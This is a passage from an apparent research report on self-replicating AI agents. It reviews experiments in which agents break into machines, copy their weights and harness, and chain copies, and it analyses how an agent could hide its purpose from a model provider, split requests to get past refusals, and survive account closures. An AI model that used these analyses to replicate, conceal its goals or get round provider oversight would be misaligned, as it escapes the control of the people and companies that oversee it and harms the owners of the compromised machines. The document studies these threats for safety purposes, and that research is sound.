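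The hosted model's values and refusals, which the agent's owner cannot remove, can also limit replication. If the hosted model makes every decision, it can decline to start another copy, even if the agent's own model would have started one. This protection depends on the hosted model's judgement. An agent may describe its purpose falsely, and the hosted model may not object to copying an agent to a new server, since people also do this for harmless reasons.

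The result is a trade-off: the less the agent shows the provider, the more its own model must do.

| What the agent sends | What the provider sees | What the agent's own model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions with the purpose removed | Isolated technical problems | All the handling, as well as dividing up the task and combining the answers |
| The full record, when it notices a problem | The activity up to each request | Notice gaps and carry out the answers |
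| The full record, at fixed intervals | The activity up to each review | Carry out the answers and work alone between reviews |
| Every step | Nearly everything, as it happens | Almost nothing |

Using several providers does not remove the trade-off. Each company would see only part of the activity, but the agent's own model would have to decide what to send to each one and combine the answers.

Better small models ease this limit, and the improvement need not be in general ability. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to coordinate other models, and it scored 37.1 percent, slightly more than GPT-5 with ordinary tools. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a 9-billion-parameter model that made almost perfect decisions about when to ask when it was given an estimate of its own accuracy. Without the estimate, it was right about 84 percent of the time. An agent with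 a small model trained this way could reveal less and still get useful help, though a general test of the model's ability might not show the improvement.

### Which model is the agent

Wiedmann and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its harness, so neither the small model nor the hosted one is the agent. Under occasional delegation, the hosted model acts much like an outside consultant. Under full delegation, it makes the agent's choices, while the files on the agent's machine hold the goal and history that connect them.

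A fully delegating agent therefore copies only its software, its keys, a written goal and a record of past events. The ability to pursue the goal stays on the provider's servers. If the provider replaces the model, every copy that uses it may start to behave differently on the same day. A parent and child that use different providers may act differently from the start, even with identical files. If no available model will pursue the written goal, none of the copies will do anything.

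A copy that also carries a small model is less dependent on its provider. After losing its account, it can still run, look for another provider and attempt the hard steps itself. In the running example, each attempt at a further replication would succeed only about 0.7 percent of the time, but the copy could keep trying.

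## The case that replicating agents do not need hosted models

An agent whose copies all rely on the same hosted model can lose them all on the same day. Some researchers conclude that depending on a provider is a weakness, and that successful replicating agents will avoid it because downloadable models are already good enough. Guan and colleagues explicitly argue part of this case. The rest comes from Palisade's replication experiment and from measurements of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones.

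The risk of a shared dependence is easy to underestimate because it does not change the average number of surviving copies. Suppose an agent has 50 copies that share one account, and each day there is a 5 percent chance that the provider closes it. After 30 days, there is a 21 percent chance that all 50 are still running and a 79 percent chance that none are. Now suppose that each copy runs its own model, and each day there is a separate 5 percent chance that someone finds and stops it. On average, about 11 copies will be left after 30 days in both cases. But when each copy runs its own model, the chance that all 50 are gone is less than 1 in 100,000, and any survivors can make more copies.

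The real difference is probably smaller. Finding one copy can help expose others that behave alike, so their losses are not fully independent, and copies that rent models from several providers do not all fail together. Still, the example shows why someone who wanted an agent to last might accept a weaker model.

### A worm that needs no provider

Guan and colleagues built their worm to test whether a replicating agent can do without hosted models. It ran on a 2025 open-weight model that fits on one data-centre GPU. They did not retrain the model, and they kept the worm from using any keys to commercial models it might find.

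The test network had 33 virtual machines, a mix of servers, workstations and small connected devices, and the researchers gave each one at least one known kind of weakness. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a single machine and left it alone for seven days. Guan and colleagues report that it gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, about 62 percent of the network. Copies made further copies for five generations on average, and for seven in the longest runs.

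Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to gain control of a machine succeeded. But when one copy failed, another could try the same machine later and work out a different approach, so repeated attempts made up for much of the model's weakness.

The claim that provider controls are "structurally irrelevant" follows from this design, since even perfect controls would not have stopped a worm that uses no provider. Guan and colleagues accept, however, that a future worm could add hosted models where the controls on them are imperfect. Their result therefore shows that provider controls cannot prevent every kind of replication, but not how much more a worm with a hosted model could do.

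The experiment also made self-sufficiency easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their parallel runs, so a shared pool handled the worm's model requests, and a new copy did not have to get a model working on the machine it had taken over. They tested that step separately, on machines with real GPUs, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The network also had no antivirus software or active monitoring, every machine could reach every other, and there were no well-protected machines for the worm to waste time on. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether it could find rare weak targets among many strong ones, or stay hidden.

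It was also slow, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. Guan and colleagues put the time to reach half the network at about five days. Defenders would have longer to respond than they do with a conventional worm, though faster hardware will shorten that time.

### How a harness supplies missing knowledge

Earlier studies had mostly found small open-weight models too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues explain the difference by separating a model's knowledge from its reasoning ability. A small model can store fewer facts, so it may correctly identify what is wrong with a machine but fail to recall the exact commands needed. The harness can supply these facts by adding them to the prompt when the model needs them.

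Their harness divides the work into phases and shows the model only the guidance and tools for the current one. It searches a collection of technical documents for material relevant to the model's current hypothesis, and it keeps a permanent record of findings that would otherwise drop out of the model's context window. It also makes some decisions that a weak model makes badly. For example, it forces the agent to drop an approach after repeated failures, which partly answers the objection that a weak model doesn't notice when it is stuck.

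The best evidence that this works comes from three extra machines whose weaknesses became public only after the model's training had ended, so it could not have learned about them in training. Given the published information at the time of the attempt, the model still gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent).

The harness also helped the worm copy itself. The model kept making small errors when it set up software on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote tools to handle the standard steps. The model only had to step in when the standard procedure failed. With these tools, the worm installed a working copy on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over.

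The broader claim, that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, is less secure. Guan and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and the earlier tests used different tasks as well as a different harness. The failures in their own tests also point to a limit on how much supplying the right document can help, since the model still has to write working code. In 66 percent of the failed attempts to gain control, the model identified the weakness and picked a suitable technique but then wrote faulty code.

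Once someone writes knowledge into a replicating agent's harness, every copy gets it at no extra cost, whereas a hosted model's provider charges for each answer and sees each question. But a harness covers only the situations its writers foresaw or could find documents about, while a hosted model can help with faults nobody anticipated. A good harness would also improve a hosted model's results, so although it lifts a small model towards the level that replication requires, it may not narrow the gap between that model and the best ones.

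### Copying a whole model between machines

In Guan and colleagues' main runs, the copies shared a pool of model capacity. In Air and colleagues' test at Palisade, each copy needed its own model. The agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, move a complete model, harness and prompt onto it, and get the new model answering requests. The hosted models installed Qwen3.5-122B, one of the open-weight models in the test, instead of their own weights.

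| Model | Type | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hosted | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 25 | 0 (0%) |

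These rates exclude runs in which a model refused, and some models refused often. A 27-billion-parameter model on one GPU did as well as GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and twice as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025. It also did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, but that difference could be chance because each model had fewer than 50 runs. The smaller model is also a newer generation and used a different harness.

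Opus 4.6 gained full control of the server in 35 of 36 runs, against 28 of 48 for the 27-billion-parameter model, and was better at getting the copy to work afterwards. The smaller model nearly always managed to move the weights once it had control, but the model server on the new machine started in only 16 of 27 runs. These failures are much like the earlier example of the crashed model server. If outside help had raised the smaller model's success rate at starting the model server to Opus 4.6's 34 in 35, its overall success rate would have risen from 33 to about 55 percent.

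But agents might not need to rent a stronger model to get past this stage. Air and colleagues attribute most failures here more to timed-out file transfers and full context windows than to a lack of ability. A better harness could prevent both problems. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter model with a simple harness copied itself in 70 percent of attempts when it already had access to the new machine.

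The experiment has limits similar to those of the worm study. Each server had a single easy weakness and no defences, and left its login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The prompt gave the agent the target's address, and the target always had the GPUs and disk space that the copy needed. The experiment did not test whether an agent could find such reachable, weakly protected machines on the open internet, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

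### Three copies in a row

A single copy is not much of a threat, so Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make copies. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19 percent of runs against the first server. From there, the copy succeeded in 9 percent of runs against a second server with a different weakness, and the next copy in 6 percent against a third. The chance of all three in a row is

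0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. If Claude Opus 4.6 kept up its 81 percent at each step, its chance would be 0.81³, or about 53 percent. On these figures the hosted model is some 500 times more likely to complete the chain.

That comparison depends on several assumptions. Air and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 only against the first server. Qwen's falling success rates suggest that the later servers were harder, and if Opus's rate fell in the same proportion, its chance of completing the chain would be about 8 percent. The comparison also assumes that every copy keeps using Opus. Opus installs Qwen, so if Opus does only the first step and the copies continue without it, the chance of completing the chain is 0.4 percent.

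The calculation also allows only one try at each server. If the agent can try again, and each try is independent of the others, the gap closes quickly:

| Tries allowed at each server | Qwen3.5-122B | Claude Opus 4.6, if 81% holds throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 3 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 25% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 79% | almost 100% |

An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds would need about 33 attempts on average to complete the chain with Qwen and about 4 with Opus. The hosted model's advantage has shrunk from a factor of 500 to a factor of 9. A replication in these experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, so the open-weight agent would need roughly a day if failed attempts take as long.

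This is the best argument for doing without a provider, but it fails where retries are not independent. A model that lacks the ability to deal with a certain server will fail there however often it tries. In the worm study, copies had seven days to repeat attempts that succeeded 44 percent of the time. That should have been enough to compromise nearly every machine if failures were random, but about 30 percent remained uncompromised, which hints that some failures were not random. Outside a laboratory, failed attempts can also alert the machine's owner.

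In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes, from a single prompt and with no retries. This shows that a small open-weight model can complete such a chain against easy targets, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The models in these experiments are already old, so the case also depends on how quickly downloadable models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that a publicly available hosted model had first reached its score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. For the best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

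Other general estimates are slightly higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, and concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours.

Open-weight models lag further behind hosted models in hacking, which matters more to an agent that spreads by breaking into machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure came from short tasks that test one skill. The 7-month figure came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where the best open-weight model got only as far as a hosted model released almost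 seven months before it. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Results from the autumn are similar:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, reached that figure for GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model.
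- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, credit the same model with an ability that Anthropic had announced in a hosted model five months before.
- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model whose weights came out in November matched a hosted model from June on three new simulated networks.

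A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore three to four months in general ability and four to seven in hacking.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on a security engineer's job of reading a report about an attack and writing a rule to detect it in a company's logs. When every model had enough turns to finish, the open-weight models GLM-5.3-flash and Kimi K3 scored 0.74 and 0.72 out of 1. The two best hosted models, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, scored 0.71 and 0.69. Garg and colleagues treat the leaders as tied. The whole test cost $2 with GLM-5.3-flash and $50 with Claude Opus 5. However, the hosted models did not include Anthropic's Claude Fable, which led Raschka's comparison.

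Open-weight models trailed hosted models by much more on an unfamiliar task. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) gave models the weights of a small language model and asked them to work out how it was trained, or to change its behaviour by editing the weights directly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6, while Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the four open-weight models, scored 7.5. Qwen3.8-27B had scored 0.68 on the detection task, almost level with the best hosted models. The paper did not test the largest open-weight models, so the gap between the best open-weight and hosted models may be narrower.

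Kimi K3 shows a similar split within computer security. It was among the leaders at writing detection rules but far behind in a British and American government test of its cyberattack ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

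One likely reason for the unevenness is that models do best at work that is common in their training data, and open-weight developers may concentrate on widely watched tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. A small model should be relatively good at renting a server and installing software, because these tasks are common and well documented publicly. But a hosted model's lead would be largest on problems such as an obscure fault on an unusual machine, where a prepared harness would also help least.

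The published lags are also based on models too large for most replicating agents to host themselves. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At about one byte each, as in the copies of Qwen3.5-122B, its weights would fill at least fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. An agent could pay a company that runs such a model, and because the weights are public, it could switch to another company if the first cut it off, but it would again depend on a hosted model.

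Small models are catching up too. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. At a tenfold reduction each year, a 27-billion-parameter model would match today's 1.1-trillion-parameter one in a little over a year and a half. Puri warns that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks, so real ability may spread more slowly. But on tasks like the detection test, a 27-billion-parameter model has nearly caught up already.

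### When renting would still pay

Whether a hosted model is worth its risks depends on how much it improves each attempt and how much sooner it gets a copy shut down. If attempts take the same time and suitable targets are equally easy to find, a copy that rents will produce more offspring than one that relies on its own model when

*s*(rented) × *T*(rented) > *s*(own) × *T*(own)

where *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *T* is how long the copy survives. With Palisade's figures for an easy server, 81 percent for Opus 4.6 and 33 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, the renting copy comes out ahead only if it lasts at least 41 percent as long as the independent one. Suppose instead that the agent's own model succeeds 6 percent of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did against the third server, and that the hosted model still manages 81 percent. The renting copy then needs to last only about 7 percent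 as long, so even an account that the provider soon closes could be worth having.

Scarce GPUs can also favor copies that call a hosted model. Where GPUs are scarce, these copies can run on many more machines than copies that run their own model, unless the latter can share another copy's GPU, as the worm's lighter copies did.

An agent can carry a small model and rent a stronger one only for the hard steps. It gives up little by renting, apart from the fees and whatever its requests reveal. This weakens the prediction that replicating agents will avoid hosted models, but not the claim that they can manage without them. A cautious designer would still avoid making copies that stop working when one company closes an account.

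Renting a stronger hosted model is most valuable when an agent gets only one chance at a difficult step, because it cannot make up for a weak model by trying again. Renting is also worth more to an agent that must act soon, since one that can wait a few months may be able to download a model with the same ability. An agent that can wait and has many easy targets has the least reason to rent.

The supply of easy targets could shrink, however. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the software's owners fix them before open-weight models catch up, an agent limited to its own model will be able to compromise fewer machines and will gain more from using a hosted model.

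## What experiments show when a weak model calls a stronger one

The benefit of calling a hosted model depends on how much of its ability the weaker model can use. Researchers have measured this in a few experiments on misuse and in many more on ordinary work, such as repairing software and answering questions about long documents. The gains range from almost nothing to nearly the stronger model's full ability, and much of the difference comes from which of the two models runs the task.

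### Misuse with a weak and a strong model together

Later work on misuse builds on the 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues. The strongest model they tested was Claude 3 Opus, and the weak ones included Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. These models are old now, but the way Jones and colleagues stated the problem is less dated.

An adversary has a set of models and a pass/fail test for their outputs. At each turn, it reads a transcript of every model used so far, with each prompt and reply, then picks a model and writes the next prompt. It wins when a reply passes the test and loses after a fixed number of failed turns. A replicating agent roughly fits this description if the set contains its own model and a hosted one, and the test is whether a new copy works.

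The adversary must be unable to produce the harmful output alone, because otherwise it would gain nothing from the models. Jones and colleagues mainly studied automated misuse, where a person chooses one strategy in advance and the rest runs without human help.

In the main experiment, the goal was to produce a program that did a stated job but contained a deliberate security flaw. There were 100 programming problems, with three possible flaws for each. The strong models nearly always refused these requests. Most of the weak models complied but often could not write a program that worked. In the combined condition, a weak model and a strong model both contributed to the program, and a person had decided beforehand how to divide the work.

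There were two baselines for each model. In one, it got the whole task in a single request. In the other, it did both parts of the divided task itself, which shows whether a gain comes from the second model or just from working in smaller steps. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43 percent of the time together, and neither got above about 3 percent alone. Results for the other pairs varied widely (the "alone" column gives the better of the two baselines):

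| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Sonnet | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 39% | 39% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 42% | 40% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 24% | 30% | 31% |

With Opus as the strong model, success ranged from 4 to 50 percent depending on the weak model. With Llama 2 70B as the weak model, success ranged only from 39 to 43 percent across the three strong models. At face value, the choice of weak model mattered far more than the choice of strong model, which supports the view that the agent's own ability sets the limit.

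But the strong model's part of the job was fairly easy. Jones and colleagues set problems at the level of an advanced programming class, and even Haiku, the weakest of the three Claude models, could apparently write most of the programs. Once the strong model can do its part, extra ability doesn't help. The choice of strong model would probably matter much more on a harder task, such as diagnosing a fault that only the best hosted models can identify. The comparison is also uneven because the strong models all came from one family and the weak ones from two.

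The results also don't show that a weak model needs to be large or generally capable. Mistral 7B has a tenth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B but did better with Opus. A weak model's score alone was a poor guide to how well it did with help. Mistral 7B and Mixtral scored almost the same alone, but with Opus one reached 50 percent and the other 31. Llama 2 70B was nearly useless alone but did well with help.

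A person had planned the division of work, so the weak model did not have to notice that it needed help or decide what to ask. The table therefore mostly shows how well each weak model could finish a job that someone else had organised. GPT-4 did the grading, so some individual scores may be wrong, but a jump from 3 to 43 percent is too large for grading errors to explain.

### When the weak model decides what to ask

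Jones and colleagues also had the weak model write the requests itself, on 130 hacking tasks that each called for a single script. The gains were smaller. Mixtral's success rate went from 11 percent alone to 22 percent with Opus. Mistral 7B, which had done better than Mixtral in the main experiment, went from 2 to 5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The tasks were also different, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from having the weak model write the requests.

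In a third experiment, the models wrote messages meant to lower readers' opinion of a politician, with GPT-4 playing the readers. The advantage of combining Mistral 7B with Opus grew from 5 percent when a message had to persuade one reader to 33 percent when it had to persuade two at once. A strong model may therefore help more on harder tasks, though the experiment did not test real people.

A stricter test came a year later. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, had a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model both split up each question and assemble the final answer from a strong model's replies. They define the strong model's contribution, which they call misuse uplift, as

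success rate with the strong model's help − the weak model's success rate alone

Properly measuring what a weak model gains by calling a stronger one requires questions that the weak model cannot answer, that a safety-trained strong model refuses, and that a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. About 1 percent of the 4,800 candidate questions met all three conditions. That left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, plus some in computer security.

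On its own, the small model did little better than guess on these questions. GPT-5 got 1 percent right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The two models together got 45 percent right, using at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3 percent right when asked directly and 42 percent when combined with the small model. Both strong models also refused more than half of the smaller questions, so refusals still helped somewhat.

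The small model's skill at dividing up a question affected its scores. After further training in that skill alone, and with more sub-questions allowed, its score rose from 52 to 69 percent with OpenAI's o3 and from 45 to 51 percent with GPT-5. Brown and colleagues found that better splitting explained the improvement from training, and the small model still did not know the answers. This is evidence that how a weak model uses a stronger one matters, and that a weak model can get better at this without knowing more.

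However, on questions that the strong model would answer, splitting the question into pieces gave worse results than asking it whole. A replicating agent with an ordinary-looking problem, such as a crashed model server, would do better to send the whole problem. It would gain from splitting only where the provider would refuse the full request, and defences that link a customer's separate requests could remove some of that gain.

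Fifty questions is a small sample, and choosing questions that weak models get wrong makes the gain larger than it would be on a typical task. Each question also had a fixed set of possible answers. The small model didn't have to act on what it learned, and weak models often fail to carry out advice.

### Which steps need a stronger model

A weak model benefits from calling a stronger one only on steps that the stronger one does better. In AgentFloor, a benchmark published in May 2026, Karmakar and Chatterjee compared 16 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters with GPT-5 over 16,542 runs. Each model worked alone, so the benchmark does not test delegation, but it gives some idea of which steps would be worth delegating.

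The 30 tasks form six levels. The lowest requires only following instructions, and the highest requires planning over many steps while respecting fixed constraints. Overall, the best open-weight model, with 26 billion parameters, completed 60.0 percent of its runs and GPT-5 completed 59.6 percent. The open-weight model beat GPT-5 on the lowest level, matched it on tasks with a single tool call, and was within nine points of it on the next three levels. On the highest level, the open-weight model completed none of its runs and GPT-5 completed 10 percent.

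A completed task cost about 0.2 cents with the open-weight model on a desktop computer and 3.3 cents with GPT-5. An agent that rented a hosted model for every routine step would often pay fifteen times as much for the same result.

An agent would most need help with long planning, but a hosted model that succeeds 10 percent of the time provides little. In the formula for delegation, the hosted model's chance of success, *q*, would be only 0.10 on such tasks, however well the agent handled its requests. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones can keep to a plan for much longer, so *q* is probably higher now. Small models have also improved, and we can't tell from the benchmark whether the gap between small and hosted models has grown.

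The models also failed in different ways. On the long planning tasks, the 26-billion-parameter model ran out of steps in 41 percent of its runs and called tools that did not exist in another 36 percent. GPT-5 never invented a tool and more often gave up early. A harness can call a stronger model when an agent gives up, but if the agent keeps calling nonexistent tools, the harness has to catch the error.

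Some failures could be fixed by changing the prompt, without calling a stronger model. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 0 to 5 successes in five attempts at one planning task when the prompt told it that it had to submit its answer. The same sentence had no effect on four other models. An instruction to plan before acting worsened the performance of all four models that received it. Whoever writes a replicating agent's harness would have to tune it to the particular model, and might have to retune it after changing models.

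The benchmark has only five tasks at each level and uses simulated tools that never break or change. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* found a similar pattern on web research and programming, where small agents matched large ones on simple tasks but fell behind as tasks became more complex.

### A small agent with a stronger adviser

Anthropic tested its advisor tool, the closest match to occasional delegation, on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its small model Haiku answered 19.7 percent correctly alone and 41.2 percent with Opus as an adviser. Haiku with the adviser cost 85 percent less per task than the mid-sized Sonnet working alone but scored 29 percent lower, so on this test, running a somewhat better model raised accuracy more than giving the small model access to the best adviser.

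Sonnet gained much less from the same adviser on software tasks in several programming languages. Its success rate rose by 2.7 percentage points and its cost fell by 11.9 percent, presumably because good advice helped it avoid wasted steps. Anthropic did not give a score for Opus alone in its product announcement, so these figures do not show how much of Opus's ability the smaller models gained.

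A useful measure for that is the share of the gap recovered:

(combined score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score − weak model's score)

Sowietzki and colleagues report how much of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one closes when the weak model can ask the strong one for help. This share is 0 if the help is worthless and 1 if the pair does as well as the strong model alone. Their learned controller, which decided when the weaker model should ask, recovered 68 percent of the gap on software repairs at 48 percent of the strong model's cost, 44 percent on command-line tasks at 41 percent of the cost, and 81 percent on customer service at 35 percent of the cost.

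When the weak model decided when to ask for help without the controller, it recovered only 26 percent of the gap on software repairs, 29 percent on command-line tasks and 58 percent on customer service. It was already good at customer service, with a 72.5 percent success rate alone. It made the worst use of help on the tasks where it performed worst alone.

Sowietzki and colleagues also compared advice with routing, which sends a whole task to one model or the other. RouteLLM chooses before the task begins. FrugalGPT lets the weak model try first and passes the task on if a scoring program rates the result too low. AutoMix has the weak model check its own answer before deciding whether to pass the task on. On software repairs, the results were:

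| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 18% | $11.48 |
| Weaker system decides when to ask | 29% | $15.77 |
| RouteLLM | 30% | $25.03 |
| FrugalGPT | 31% | $22.61 |
| Learned controller decides when to ask | 48% | $22.09 |
| AutoMix | 52% | $59.68 |
| Strong model alone | 62% | $45.90 |

AutoMix solved slightly more tasks than the controller, but it cost more than using the strong model for everything, which would have solved even more. Poor judgement about when to call the strong model can therefore waste money as well as cause failed tasks, which matters for an agent that has to earn or steal what it spends.

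Routing is difficult partly because a task's description may not reveal how hard the task is. *SWE-Router* points out that one bug report can stem from a typing error and a similar one from a fault spread across many files. It lets the cheap model work for a few turns, then uses the partial record to decide whether to switch. A replicating agent faces the same uncertainty when a new machine fails to respond.

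An agent can partly make up for badly timed requests for help by asking more often. Sowietzki and colleagues made a weak model consult a stronger one at every opportunity. Raising the limit from four requests per task to ten increased its success rate on software repairs from 34 to about 55 percent, but lowered it on customer service tasks.

Both models were hosted ones from Google. The weaker one, Gemini 3 Flash, may use advice better than a small model on a single GPU would, so the reported shares could be too high for a replicating agent.

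### When the stronger model runs the task

Results depend much less on the weak model when the strong one directs the work. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) paired small models on a local computer with the hosted model GPT-4o to answer questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents, which only the local models could read.

The local model and GPT-4o worked together in two ways. In the first, they exchanged messages freely until GPT-4o gave an answer. In the second, GPT-4o wrote a short program that cut the document into pieces and turned the question into many one-step jobs. The local model did the jobs, and GPT-4o combined the results. GPT-4o alone, with the full document, answered 72 percent of the questions correctly.

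| Local model | Alone | Free conversation | GPT-4o divides the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 21% | 52% | 66% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 14% | 24% | 68% |

The best and worst local models ended up 39 points apart in free conversation, but only 5 points apart when GPT-4o divided the work. The same small Qwen model recovered 16 percent of the gap in conversation and 92 percent when it only had to do one-step jobs. Small models did badly on instructions with several parts and lost track in long texts, so removing both demands removed most of the difference between the local models.

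The version that divided up the work got better results than the free-form conversations and cost only 4 to 5 cents per question, compared with 1 to 3 cents for the conversations and 23 cents for GPT-4o alone. These models are from 2024, and newer small ones would probably do better in conversation.

A strong model can therefore direct a task without reading all the material. For a replicating agent, this would hide some of the logs and files from the provider. But GPT-4o needed the question to divide it up. A hosted model directing replication would likewise need a lot of information about the goal, unless the agent's own model disguised it.

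Newer work finds the same thing on tasks that require action. In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), the hosted model GPT-6.1 Sol ran long programming tasks and passed the searching, reading and testing to a small model on local hardware. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 29 of 50 tasks alone at $2.11 each. With a 27-billion-parameter helper, it also solved 29, and the bill for the hosted model fell to $0.70 each. With a 2-billion-parameter helper that fits on a laptop, it solved 30 at $0.71 each. The helpers were far too weak to do this work alone. On 30 of these tasks, the larger one solved five and the smaller one solved none.

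This result weakens the case against full delegation, which assumed that the agent would have to pay for every step. A tiny local model cut the cost of hosted calls by about two thirds with no loss in tasks solved. The provider received about 47 calls per task instead of 176, but these included the plan and the main code changes, so it could see the purpose of the work about as well as before. The median task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

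However, the results depended on how the models divided the work. The strong model had a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. Without that instruction, the pair with the 2-billion-parameter helper solved 22 tasks, seven fewer than GPT-6.1 Sol alone.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. Their test had agents rebuild a program they could run but whose code they couldn't read, with a strong lead model given either strong or cheap assistants. When cheap assistants only explored how the program behaved and drafted plans, the team achieved 47.5 percent of the gain that strong assistants provided, for 13.9 percent of the extra cost. When cheap assistants wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead model alone and cost more.

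By this standard, an agent that asks a hosted model for advice and then carries it out itself has the roles the wrong way round, because it gives the weak model the job that weak models did worst. The comparison may overstate the problem for replication, where carrying out advice often means running a few exact commands rather than writing a program. It would apply more to breaking into machines, since the model in Guan and colleagues' worm study often had the right idea but wrote faulty code.

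Two other studies vary which model leads. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 combinations of five lead model sizes and five specialist model sizes on building management. Better specialists gave only limited gains under a weak lead, because the lead decided how to break up the task, which specialist to use and in what order. A strong lead with small specialists did nearly as well as the best combination. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as leads and found a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model noticeably weaker than larger ones at assigning work and combining the answers. A replicating agent could run a model of about that size on one GPU.

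### Small models trained to lead

Without training, small models tend to choose badly among the models they can call. In experiments by Su and colleagues, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model called GPT-5 whether or not it needed to, while GPT-5 in the same role tended to call its smaller relative, GPT-5-mini. They considered simply telling a model to call others when necessary too unreliable.

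The trained 8-billion-parameter model did much better. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct results, low cost, speed, and following the user's preferences among tools. On a customer-service test, it called a large model in about 40 percent of its steps and beat an agent that used the large model for every step, at about 30 percent of the cost. On the exam questions, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and was 2.5 times as efficient.

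Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a plan of up to five steps. For each step, the plan names the model to use, gives it an instruction and lists which earlier answers it may see. Across seven tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, the small model and its team averaged 77.3 percent. GPT-5, the best of the models it could call, averaged 74.8 percent alone. Training used only 960 problems, which was apparently enough for the small model to learn to give different models different roles and have one check another's work.

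So a small model can make up the whole gap and slightly more, at least on problems that include all the information needed and have answers a program can check. This is the best evidence that a model too weak to do the hard steps itself can still get help with them. Companies have good commercial reasons to build and release such models, and an agent's owner could start from one instead of training their own.

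It is less clear that the skill would carry over to replication. Nielsen and colleagues' model wrote its plan at the start and did not have to react to a machine that behaved unexpectedly. Su and colleagues' model acted over many turns and generalised well to tools it had not seen in training, but its tasks had a known correct outcome and its simulated environments gave clear feedback. A self-funding agent would have to keep going for weeks, far longer than either experiment lasted.

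### From these results to replication

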